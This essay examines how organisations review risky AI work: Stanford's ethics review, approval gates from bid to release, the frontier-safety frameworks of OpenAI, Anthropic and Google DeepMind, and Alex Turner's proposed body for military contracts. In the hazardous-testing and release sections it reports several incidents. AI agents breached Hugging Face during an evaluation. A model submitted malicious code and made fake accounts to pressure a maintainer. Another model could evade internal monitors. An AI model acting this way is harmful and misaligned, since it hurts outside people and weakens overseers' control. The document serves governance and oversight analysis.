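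Early review has not proved much better. Four of the sixteen Stanford interviewees (25%) could name a concrete change, but the two groups are too different for a fair comparison with the 17%. Stanford's process does add a reader who can ask follow-up questions while the team still wants the money. One engineer there, wanting to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel, reported spending two hours with colleagues "coming up with bad ways of using this technology", which is exactly what a statement is supposed to make researchers do.

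A language model can now write a plausible page of risks and mitigations in seconds, so a fluent statement is poor evidence that anyone has thought about the project. Bernstein and colleagues considered holding a short meeting with every team whose proposal did not pass immediately, instead of asking for a written reply. That now looks like the better choice for dual-use work, because a conversation is harder to fake.

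Making the statement voluntary would reduce the boilerplate, but the researchers who most need the prompt would not write one. Computer scientists interviewed for *That's important, but* (2023) agreed that unintended consequences mattered but did not try to anticipate them in their own research. At Stanford, 92% of the interviewees had never been through a structured ethics review other than the ESR.

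### Delay

In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Michael Bernstein said he had expected researchers to complain about red tape and was surprised that every respondent would submit again. The burden on applicants was small. They wrote about a page, and discussion took one or two weeks before a year-long project. No interviewee wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they would not have time for a heavier process. One engineer whose proposal went back more than once called the last round "a little bit like busy work", because the questions could no longer change the design. Chairs can prevent some of this by asking, before each new round, which decision the applicant's answers might change.

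Reviewers' time is the tighter limit. Magnus said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that having staff or junior researchers screen proposals first could halve the number that faculty need to read.

Software can help applicants too. The head of an Austrian research institution's ethics committee built a prototype, described in *EthicAlly* (2025), that uses AI to help social scientists spot ethical problems and prepare for review faster. The developer does not propose automating the committee's work. Leaving review to the committee seems right for dual-use projects as well, since a team could otherwise keep rewording its statement until the software approved it.

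### Research that nobody proposes

Review could also deter useful work. Some of the Stanford engineers worried that fear of possible harms would keep researchers away from important questions. One argued that research becomes more important to pursue when its outcome raises ethical concerns. This is a strong argument for testing dangerous capabilities to find hazards before someone else does, but a weaker one for building new hazards. A panel can often separate the two, as the invented panel did when it asked for crashes instead of exploits.

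The ESR supported every proposal in its first year, so refusals did not deter anyone. But the survey reached only applicants whose projects HAI wanted to fund. It would have missed any researcher who read the form and then dropped a risky idea or took it elsewhere.

Bernstein and colleagues reply that the review does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can apply to other funders. That is true while few funders have such a panel, but they acknowledge that the question would need to be reconsidered if the practice spread. This argument hardly applies inside a company, because an employee usually cannot take a rejected project to another funder. A company's panel therefore has an even stronger duty than a university's to publish its criteria and give researchers written reasons.

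Other people worry that the panel is too lenient. At least one member wanted to veto several of the first-year projects, and 20 of the 26 survey respondents agreed that the ESR should have the power to reject proposals. Five of the interviewees who agreed wanted proposals to be rejected only after researchers had a real chance to revise them. An organisation that adopts the procedure should count the proposals that teams withdraw after reading the form or the panel's first comments, and ask those teams why, because some will have dropped a bad idea and others a good one that they expected the panel to dislike.

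## Placing approval gates in a project's life

Stanford's ethics panel reviews only a project's plan, and projects change. Builders may expect an agent to find simple flaws, then discover that it can break into well-defended systems. Later approval gates let reviewers judge results, but by then the team has spent more and will push harder to continue.

| Gate | What people know by then | What stopping costs |
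|---|---|---|
| Funding or bid | The plan, the customer and the intended use | The work that went into the proposal |
| Start of training | The data, the size of the planned model and how earlier models behaved | Reserved computing time, and delay to everything that depends on the model |
| Hazardous testing | How the model does in ordinary tests, and how well the test machines are isolated | Ignorance of a danger that may exist anyway |
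| Internal use | Results of short tests, but little about long tasks | Slower work for the staff who would use the model |
| Publication | The full results and whom they could hurt | Credit for the authors, and a warning that defenders could have used |
| Release | Test results, safeguards and experience from internal use | Revenue, and perhaps a lead over competitors |

Few projects need all six gates. A contract to supply an existing model may need one before the bid and another before the customer gets access. The review body can choose the gates when it first sees the proposal, and write down who approves at each one and what evidence the team must bring. Gates are most valuable just before an irreversible step, such as signing a contract or publishing a model's weights.

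### Before a bid

Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest on 11 February 2026, after an ethics review. It had already submitted its proposal. A reviewer mainly needed to know the contest's purpose, which Google could have examined before anyone wrote the proposal.

Even so, this exit was much easier than the one from Maven, which took nine months. A bidder who withdraws loses the work on the proposal and may annoy the customer, but has not yet promised to deliver anything.

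Sales teams can fairly object that most bids fail, so fully reviewing each one would waste time on work that will never happen. A company that wins one bid in five would do five reviews for every contract. It could instead check each bid against its red lines, which takes minutes, and fully review only those that are shortlisted. It would still need to finish the full review before signing the contract.

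### Before and during training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mainly sets rules for release, but it has an earlier gate for the most dangerous models. OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself), with two capability thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is "Critical" if it opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

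A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because someone could steal it or it could do damage from inside the laboratory. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, and under the framework it was to "halt further development" until it had.

OpenAI reached this gate with its Astra model on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It had also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks after a separate security incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an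 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level.

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work despite what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that decision is better evidence for a gate than any policy document. The company also estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

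The gate was also unfinished. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after it had lost confidence that Astra was below the threshold, so staff were writing the conditions for passing the gate while training runs were on hold. A partial pause is also looser than "halt further development". OpenAI could reply that it did not designate Astra as Critical until September, when stricter controls were in place. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes treating models as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. Anyone setting up a training gate should write the passing conditions well before a model arrives, since afterwards the people drafting them will be under pressure from colleagues who want to resume training.

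Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In September, though, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The timing matters because reviewers have no model to test at the start of training, only forecasts from earlier models, so a single gate there would rest on guesses. It makes more sense to approve the start and set points at which the team must stop and test the model.

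### Before hazardous testing

Testing for dangerous capabilities may need approval, though a team may not expect this because testing looks like the cautious part of a project. Testers want to see everything the model can do. OpenAI calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, so the test setup has to contain whatever the model does.

In 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The company had stronger protections against harm from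 its customers than from its own experiments, as one would expect if the main approval gate is at release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in July 2026 while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says no harm resulted.

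An approval gate for this kind of work has to cover scope as well as purpose. Permission for "a cyber evaluation of Mythos 5" doesn't specify whether the model may contact strangers, such as the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part. The approval should name the machines and networks the model may reach, the person watching it, and the event that ends the test. The network also has to enforce the limits on access, because the attack rate did not fall when AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test.

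In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This will make some tests less realistic, and a model's skill at online research is hard to measure without websites to search. A laboratory could use copies of websites for most of these tests and require approval for each test that needs live access.

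Reviewers at this gate should seldom refuse a test outright. If a model can help an intruder, it can do so whether or not anyone has measured that ability, and cancelling the test means the organisation must make later decisions without knowing whether the model has it.

### Before internal use

A company's own staff often use a new model before anyone else. They may give it access to code, data and the systems that train its successors, so an approval gate at release comes too late to cover much of the risk. AISI similarly warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

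The OpenAI framework covers internal agents only if they are significant and substantially more capable than what came before. For Astra, OpenAI added a stricter step, a "blocking alignment evaluation process" (*Safety overview*, 2026). Internal use cannot begin until this evaluation has checked whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can pass such tests and still misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the existing evaluations had missed, after a limited group of staff had begun to use it. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks instead of single steps, and then restored access to a limited group. Withdrawing the model was fairly easy because few people had it. Internal access should therefore be approved in stages, starting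 with a small group and narrow permissions, and a named person should be able to withdraw it.

Another approach is to require all developers to wait before putting a new version to use. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. Lawmakers would initially set the period at ten days and might raise it to 90. Training could continue in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

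With a fixed wait, nobody gains by cutting the tests short. But the wait doesn't make the tests good, and it delays a safer replacement just as long as a more dangerous one, unless the emergency exception applies. A 90-day wait would also keep a company that produces a new model every three months working about one generation behind, though people who want AI development to slow down would count that as a benefit.

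### Before publication

Nobody can take back a published paper, so reviewers have to decide before publication what it will include and when it will appear. Anthropic faced that decision over HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which two years of expert review had missed. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

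This was an easy case for publication because nobody had deployed HAWK. Criminals had no systems to break into with the attack, and the people choosing the standard learned about it before banks and governments came to depend on HAWK.

If banks had already been using HAWK, it would have been better to tell them privately, give them time to replace it and publish afterwards. But they would have remained exposed to anyone else who found the flaw, and the $100,000 it cost to find is a modest sum for a criminal group or an intelligence agency. A delay protects users less when the discovery is cheaper to repeat. Reviewers at a publication gate should therefore consider how much the finding cost, as well as who relies on the flawed system and how quickly they could repair it.

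OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019. It announced the model in February but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed. In August, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave OpenAI some months to watch for abuse, but because others could replicate the model, the delay could only be temporary, whatever OpenAI found.

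### Before release

At release, the OpenAI framework works in three steps.

OpenAI first decides whether the framework applies. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, significant changes to an old model, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights, and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability. The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review body, decides doubtful cases.

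Staff then run automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out the model's abilities. The group may look beyond the scores, which is sensible because OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

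If the model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the residual risk. The group then has three possible findings:

- The safeguards are sufficient, and it recommends deployment.
- It needs further evaluation of whether they work.
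- They are insufficient, and it recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment.

The list does not include outright refusal. When the group reaches an adverse finding, it also suggests how to go ahead, and it tries to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible". This may help it keep the goodwill of product teams. It also means that the group starts by asking what would make a release acceptable, although for some releases there may be no good way to do so. Leadership makes the final decision.

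Astra went through this gate in under a month. It scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for the previous model. The rest got through, so OpenAI added filters and monitoring and at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported in its safety overview that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to.

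Whoever decides should see residual risks like that last finding at the approval gate. A reader may think OpenAI made the wrong decision, but can see what it knew at the time.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, adds a second set of conditions. It covers smaller disasters, starting with single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and rules out deployment while residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It applies to models released outside the company and, in some cases, to internal models that might escape oversight. OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Any review body could do the same. If reviewers approve a model because criminals cannot get its most advanced tools, they should record that reason, so that a later plan to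 open those tools to everyone triggers a new review.

### Reports on a schedule

Anthropic's first safety framework set a firm gate by committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies mainly on Risk Reports instead. The company publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskier internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. It now promises only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, to delay a model until it can make a strong safety case.

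Anthropic argues that a careful company that pauses alone may let careless ones set the pace, and may lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. That is a reason not to promise a pause, but it does not explain why the analysis should be done on a fixed schedule, since a company could examine every model before use and still decide to go ahead.

Under Anthropic's policy, a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant development and deployment decisions. Between reports, Anthropic also publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For public releases, this differs fairly little from an approval gate.

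The gap between deployment and review is larger for internal use. Suppose the company publishes a Risk Report on 31 March and gives its staff a much more capable model on 5 April. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research, but the policy sets no deadline for the determination. If that takes two months, the analysis is due in early July, when staff will have been using the model for three months. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision to give staff the model still looks reasonable. By then the model may have written a good deal of the company's code, and a finding that staff should have waited would come too late to prevent any harm already done. An approval gate would require the company to consider the question before staff started using the model.

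Scheduled reports can also catch things that a gate would miss. Risks can grow without any new model, for example because staff gradually give an old one more permissions or stop checking its work. Anthropic has to report where its practices have departed from what it described last time. With gates alone, nobody would ask about this until a project reached one. OpenAI does something similar on a smaller scale, deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. An organisation with enough staff should use gates for new steps and regular reports for everything already running.

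### Deadlines and silence

A gate without a deadline lets reviewers stop a project by doing nothing. Under the OpenAI framework, the advisory group has no fixed deadline but cannot "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it.

It is harder to decide what should happen when reviewers miss the deadline. If silence counts as approval, teams can plan with confidence and reviewers have a strong reason to be prompt. But suppose an organisation reviews 28 flagged projects a year, 9 of them seriously hazardous, and its reviewers miss one deadline in ten at random. About one hazardous project a year then goes ahead without review, which nearly doubles the number that get past the screen. The real figure would probably be worse, because difficult cases take longest. If silence counts as refusal, about two harmless projects a year stall needlessly, and their leads learn to avoid the review.

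When reviewers miss a deadline, the default decision should depend on whether the next step can be undone. A team can safely proceed without a reply if it wants to let ten more colleagues use a tool that fifty already have. It should need explicit approval to sign a contract, publish weights or connect a hazardous test to the internet. For those steps, a missed deadline should automatically send the file to a named person, who has a few days to decide. The team then knows when to expect an answer, and the reviewers have an incentive to respond on time because their superior will otherwise learn that they didn't.

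OpenAI's new monitoring system applies the same logic much faster. When it raises its most serious kind of alarm, OpenAI expects the on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is the safer default because a training run can restart the same afternoon, whereas an attack on someone else's computers cannot be undone.

Project teams and reviewers can both abuse a review deadline. A team may submit an incomplete file on a Friday and count the weekend as review time, while a reviewer may keep asking for one more document. It helps to start the clock only when the file is complete and to let reviewers pause it once, to send all their questions in a single list. Urgent cases need a faster route, and OpenAI reserves its own for risks that develop quickly. It would be a mistake to offer the same route for urgent launches,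 because teams usually consider their own launches urgent.

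## Deciding, overruling and escalating

An organisation should settle in advance who decides whether a project goes ahead when reviewers object, who can overrule that decision and who will be told about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published an arrangement for dangerous models.

### Decision rights at three companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group taking part. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

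Leadership receives the group's advice and also appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. It can therefore replace a member who objects too often when their term ends. The group also works closely with the head of the safety organisation. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. That executive would have to weigh safety advice against the schedule of their own research teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

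The board's power to reverse a decision is much more useful before a release than after it. A Chinese trade report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), describes the committee as having the final say on new models, including Astra. That fits OpenAI's framework if the committee examines a model before customers get it. If the review comes afterwards, the committee can still withdraw the model, but attackers will already have had some time to use it. The framework doesn't specify when the review must happen, and a company that copies the arrangement should add a rule that does. Paul Christiano, a researcher who specialises in keeping AI under human control, joined the committee in September 2026 and seems likely to use its powers. He had written that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

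At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Both must approve each Risk Report and any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then promptly send the report, their decision and the internal feedback, including any criticism from the company's own experts, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The Trust can also request an outside review of the report. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, but since both must approve a plan, a refusal by either presumably stops it.

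Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Google has since revised, staff write a response plan when tests show that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, review and approve the plan. Google did not specify who could overrule the councils, so an outsider can't tell whether a council's refusal would bind the chief executive, even though approval sounds stronger than advice.

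| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate, with or without the group | The board | The board's safety committee; employees can ask for a summary |
| Anthropic, normally | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees, who get the full report; the public gets a redacted one |
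| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | The same experts | The same two people, with the approval of the board and the Trust | Nobody named | The same people |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Staff who write the response plan | Internal councils | Nobody named | Governments, in some serious cases |

A board can normally overrule its chief executive even if the safety framework doesn't mention that power. But directors are more likely to reverse a particular decision if they have a written right to do so and receive the file than if they would have to confront management to see it.

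### When a company points to its rivals

Anthropic requires more approvals when its case relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the risk that one company's model adds when other companies' models are already dangerous.

Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance each year of carrying out a biological attack without AI, and a 5% chance with the models already on the market. Another company's model would raise the chance to 5.5%. If that model were the only one on the market, the chance would be 4%, so it would add three percentage points on its own. Its marginal risk is only half a point, because most of the people it could help can already get help elsewhere.

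The argument has some merit, since withholding the model would prevent very little, but every company can make the same argument about the others. The chance of an attack has risen by 4.5 percentage points, and each company can describe its own share as small. The argument also gets stronger as rivals become more careless. It therefore makes sense that the two executives who want to release a model cannot accept the argument on their own authority. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

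A weakness of the extra approval is that Anthropic does not define a "major role" or say who judges whether marginal risk has played one. The two executives whom the rule is meant to restrain will probably judge this themselves when they approve the report. The board and the Trust could object that the report should have come to them, but they see it only after the decision has been made. It would be safer to send the board and the Trust every report that uses the marginal-risk argument and let them decide how much it matters.

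OpenAI handles the same argument differently. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit what leadership can do, but nobody above leadership has to agree. Anthropic's rule involves more people but sets fewer limits on what they may approve, and a company could easily combine the two approaches.

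None of these arrangements would have settled the dispute over Maven, because they cover models that could cause catastrophes and Maven was a contract for fairly ordinary image recognition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the company's policy on catastrophic risk.

### A review body for government contracts

Alex Turner's draft framework for government AI contracts also describes a body to apply the red lines on weapons and surveillance discussed earlier. It is the most detailed public design for such a body, though no company is known to have adopted it. Turner wrote the framework for Google and later published a version for any company that sells both AI and cloud computing.

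The chief scientist would appoint seven members, normally to staggered two-year terms. Four would come from AI research and two from teams that handle defence or public-sector work. The seventh would come from another field, and might be a lawyer versed in the law of armed conflict. Each member would spend at least a fifth of their working time on the job, which together equals about one and a half full-time reviewers. At least four full-time staff would support them.

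Turner gave the public-sector teams two seats partly so that Google's cloud division would have less reason to oppose the body. These members would know how government contracts work, but would sit out reviews of deals their own team or reporting chain had negotiated. The other five members would have careers that do not depend on defence revenue.

Contracts would follow one of two tracks. If a contract might involve targeting, surveillance, biometric identification or predictive policing, the body would review it before anyone signed. Other contracts, such as those for translation or logistics, could go ahead at once, and the body would check them within 15 business days. One of the body's members from AI research would choose the track, which is a good safeguard because a salesperson would tend to describe a targeting tool as logistics. If that member chose the wrong track, the company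 could still be bound by a contract for up to three weeks before the body noticed.

The body would classify each contract as compliant, requiring modification or non-compliant, but it could not block one. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive could authorise the company to proceed despite an adverse finding, so the head of the cloud division could not, however large the deal. The body's only binding power would apply to deployments that the company can monitor, where nobody could remove or weaken the systems that detect and stop violations without its approval. Turner's reason is that all the other oversight depends on those systems.

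### The clock for one contract

Suppose an army wants software that ranks vehicles in drone footage, and the body confirms on Monday 5 April 2027 that it has the complete file. The body then finds that the contract crosses the red line on targeting. The table assumes that everyone uses all the time allowed and that the body votes as soon as it receives leadership's explanation.

| Step | Time allowed | Without an extension | With the full extension |
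|---|---|---|---|
| The body reaches its finding | 10 business days, or 20 | 19 April | 3 May |
| It reports the finding to the chief scientist | 2 business days | 21 April | 5 May |
| The chief scientist proceeds or passes the case to the chief executive | 2 business days | 23 April | 7 May |
| Leadership explains an override in writing | 30 days | 23 May | 6 June |
| The body sends the case to a board committee, if enough members agree | 10 business days | 7 June | 21 June |

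The chief scientist must act by the 14th business day, or by the 24th if the body needs the extension, which is a short wait for a military contract that may take months to negotiate. The whole process can take longer, because the count starts only when the file is complete, and the body itself defines what a complete file contains. Turner also sets no deadline for the chief executive. A contract under an adverse finding cannot proceed while the chief executive is deciding, so indecision delays the sale, which is safer than letting it go ahead by default.

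The draft guards less well against the body's own delays, because a contract may proceed if the body issues neither a finding nor an extension in time. Signing a contract is hard to undo, so silence should not count as approval. The risk is greatest for classified work, because only two or three of the seven members would have a security clearance. If two of them were away, a highly sensitive contract could proceed because no cleared member had time to read it.

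The clauses on the written explanation also conflict. Under one, the contract may not proceed until leadership has either begun to correct the problem or explained in writing why it is going ahead. Another gives leadership 30 days to explain after it has chosen to proceed. A company lawyer under pressure to close a deal would rely on the 30 days, which would let the company sign on 23 April and work out its reasons in May. Having to write the explanation before signing might change an executive's decision, whereas an explanation written afterwards is likely to be a defence of it. One page would be enough, provided it answered the body's finding and the executive signed it before signing the contract.

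If the body still disagrees after reading the explanation, a majority can record the disagreement. Sending the case to a board committee takes at least five of the seven votes for the red line on targeting and six for the one on surveillance. The drone contract would therefore reach the committee if the researchers and the outside expert all voted to send it, even if both public-sector members voted against.

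If both public-sector members had to sit out a vote on a surveillance contract because their own division had negotiated it, the same five members would be left to vote, one short of the six required. Read literally, the rule could keep the surveillance contracts with the most conflicts of interest away from the board. Setting the threshold as a share of the members eligible to vote would fix this.

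The committee does not have to do anything with the case. If leadership takes its full 30 days, the case reaches the committee about six weeks after the company could have signed. Turner has written that he included the route to the board partly as something to give up in negotiation. Without that route, nobody above the chief executive would have to hear about an override.

### What the override record shows

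Instead of a veto, Turner relies on a yearly report to the employees who work on the AI systems in question. The report would give the number of contracts reviewed, the number of adverse findings, and how often leadership went ahead despite them. For each decision to go ahead, it would also state whether the chief scientist or the chief executive made it, and whether the body maintained its objection.

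An employee might learn from the report, for example, that the body reviewed 40 contracts and found four non-compliant, and that the chief executive overrode three of those findings. The employee would not learn what the three contracts were for or why the chief executive approved them. The findings and explanations would stay confidential as legal advice, so that an opponent in court could not demand them. Executives may write more frankly under that protection, and Google's lawyers would probably have insisted on it. But employees could not tell from the report whether the overrides concerned a badly worded clause in harmless contracts or systems for choosing targets. The report should at least give the red line at issue in each case and a sentence on the general kind of use.

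Employees assigned to a project could ask separately about its status and decline to continue working on it if leadership had overridden a finding. Leaders who overrode a finding would then risk losing staff from the project, which would matter more if those people were hard to replace.

Counting overrides also gives leadership a reason to prevent adverse findings. An executive who doesn't want a fourth override in the report may ask the body to call the contract "requiring modification", which would not add to the count. Turner's report would partly expose this by listing how many modifications were still pending or unresolved. Employees should watch that figure as closely as the number of overrides.

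Leaders can also avoid an override by never asking for a finding. Axon's chief executive bypassed his ethics board when he announced Taser drones for schools, a use the board had never considered. A record of overrides would not have included that decision, because there was no finding to override. OpenAI's rules allow its leadership to decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so an override record would miss those decisions too. Turner's body would be harder to bypass, since it would have access to all contracts within its remit and any two members could open a review of an active one. Any organisation that adopts an override record should also count the decisions that leadership made without a review and name the person who made each one.

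### Turner's attempt to escalate the proposal

The following account of what happened inside Google in early 2026 is Turner's own. He was campaigning against the Pentagon deal and resigned over it, so he was not neutral, and he could not see what senior people did in private.

In February, Turner wrote to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, at first about the company's work for US immigration agencies. Dean suggested that he email Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business. Turner emailed all three, and none replied. As the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, he organised a petition asking Dean to oppose a similar deal at Google, and about 250 colleagues signed it. Senior managers kept assuring him that leadership would not agree to "all lawful use".

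Turner wrote the 25-page framework on his own time, and experts in military and surveillance law commented on it. On 17 March he had lunch with Dean and proposed that Dean head the new body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not disclosed the rest of the conversation. After a week of trying to reach Hassabis through managers, Turner messaged him directly on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework.

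Turner sent it to them and heard nothing. When he asked again, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him an answer would take months. He went back to the senior staff and asked them to decide whether Hassabis should see it again. They did not reply. On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed.

Google does not appear to have published a response to this account. According to Turner, Hassabis has told staff that the company's AI principles have not changed and that they should trust its review process. Turner acknowledges that Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, so that process can stop some projects. There may also have been good reasons for the silence. Any legal department would need some time to assess a 25-page policy that would affect Google's dealings with police forces and armies worldwide, and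 Google's lawyers may have told staff not to discuss an ongoing negotiation. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, so a prompt evaluation might have changed nothing.

Even on the most charitable reading, Google had no escalation path for this kind of proposal. DeepMind's chief executive had asked for an evaluation, but nobody had a deadline for providing it, and Turner had nobody to appeal to when it did not come. Nearly four weeks passed between his message to Hassabis and the news of the deal. The time limit he had proposed for reviewing the contract itself was ten business days, or about four weeks with the full extension. Whoever receives a proposal or objection of this kind should have ten business days to accept it, reject it with reasons or set a date for an answer. If they do none of these, it should go automatically to the next person up. Google might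 still have rejected the framework under this rule, but Turner would have known before the company signed.

Turner's design had its own weakness because it relied on one person. The chief scientist would appoint the members and could remove them with a written explanation. He would also receive their findings and could override them. Turner chose this arrangement because he trusted Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean left Google in August 2026, and no public information connects his departure with the deal. Under the draft, the body's chair would then have taken over his role. This was a sensible precaution, but much would have depended on whom Dean had picked.

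### Veto or recorded advice

A review body needs a veto to stop a project outright, because recorded advice can only make leaders put their names to the decision to proceed.

Recorded advice usually settles disagreements faster than a veto. In Turner's scheme, the chief scientist can end an argument in two business days. If a body with a veto refuses a contract and the sales team thinks the body misunderstood the facts, the team can only ask it to reconsider or, if there is an appeal process, use that, which also takes time. But a veto can save time earlier, because a sales team that knows the body will refuse targeting work has no reason to spend months preparing a bid. If the team expects the chief executive to overrule the body, it may prepare the bid anyway.

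The strongest argument for having reviewers advise rather than hold a veto is accountability. When a committee with a veto lets a project through, executives can say that the reviewers approved it, and the reviewers can say that they only checked it against the rules. An executive who overrides a written objection cannot shift the blame so easily. But this works only if the record is seen by someone whose opinion matters to the executive, and in Turner's scheme most of the people who see it are employees whom the executive can dismiss. It would be better to send every override to a board committee before the contract takes effect.

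Leaders are more willing to accept advice than a veto. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave ordinary decisions with their top executives, and Turner gave up a veto in the hope that Google would agree to create an advisory body. Google did not adopt his version either. One unanswered proposal is weak evidence of what companies would accept in calmer times, but it suggests that giving up the veto is not enough to persuade leaders. They may dislike a permanent record of their overrides nearly as much as a veto.

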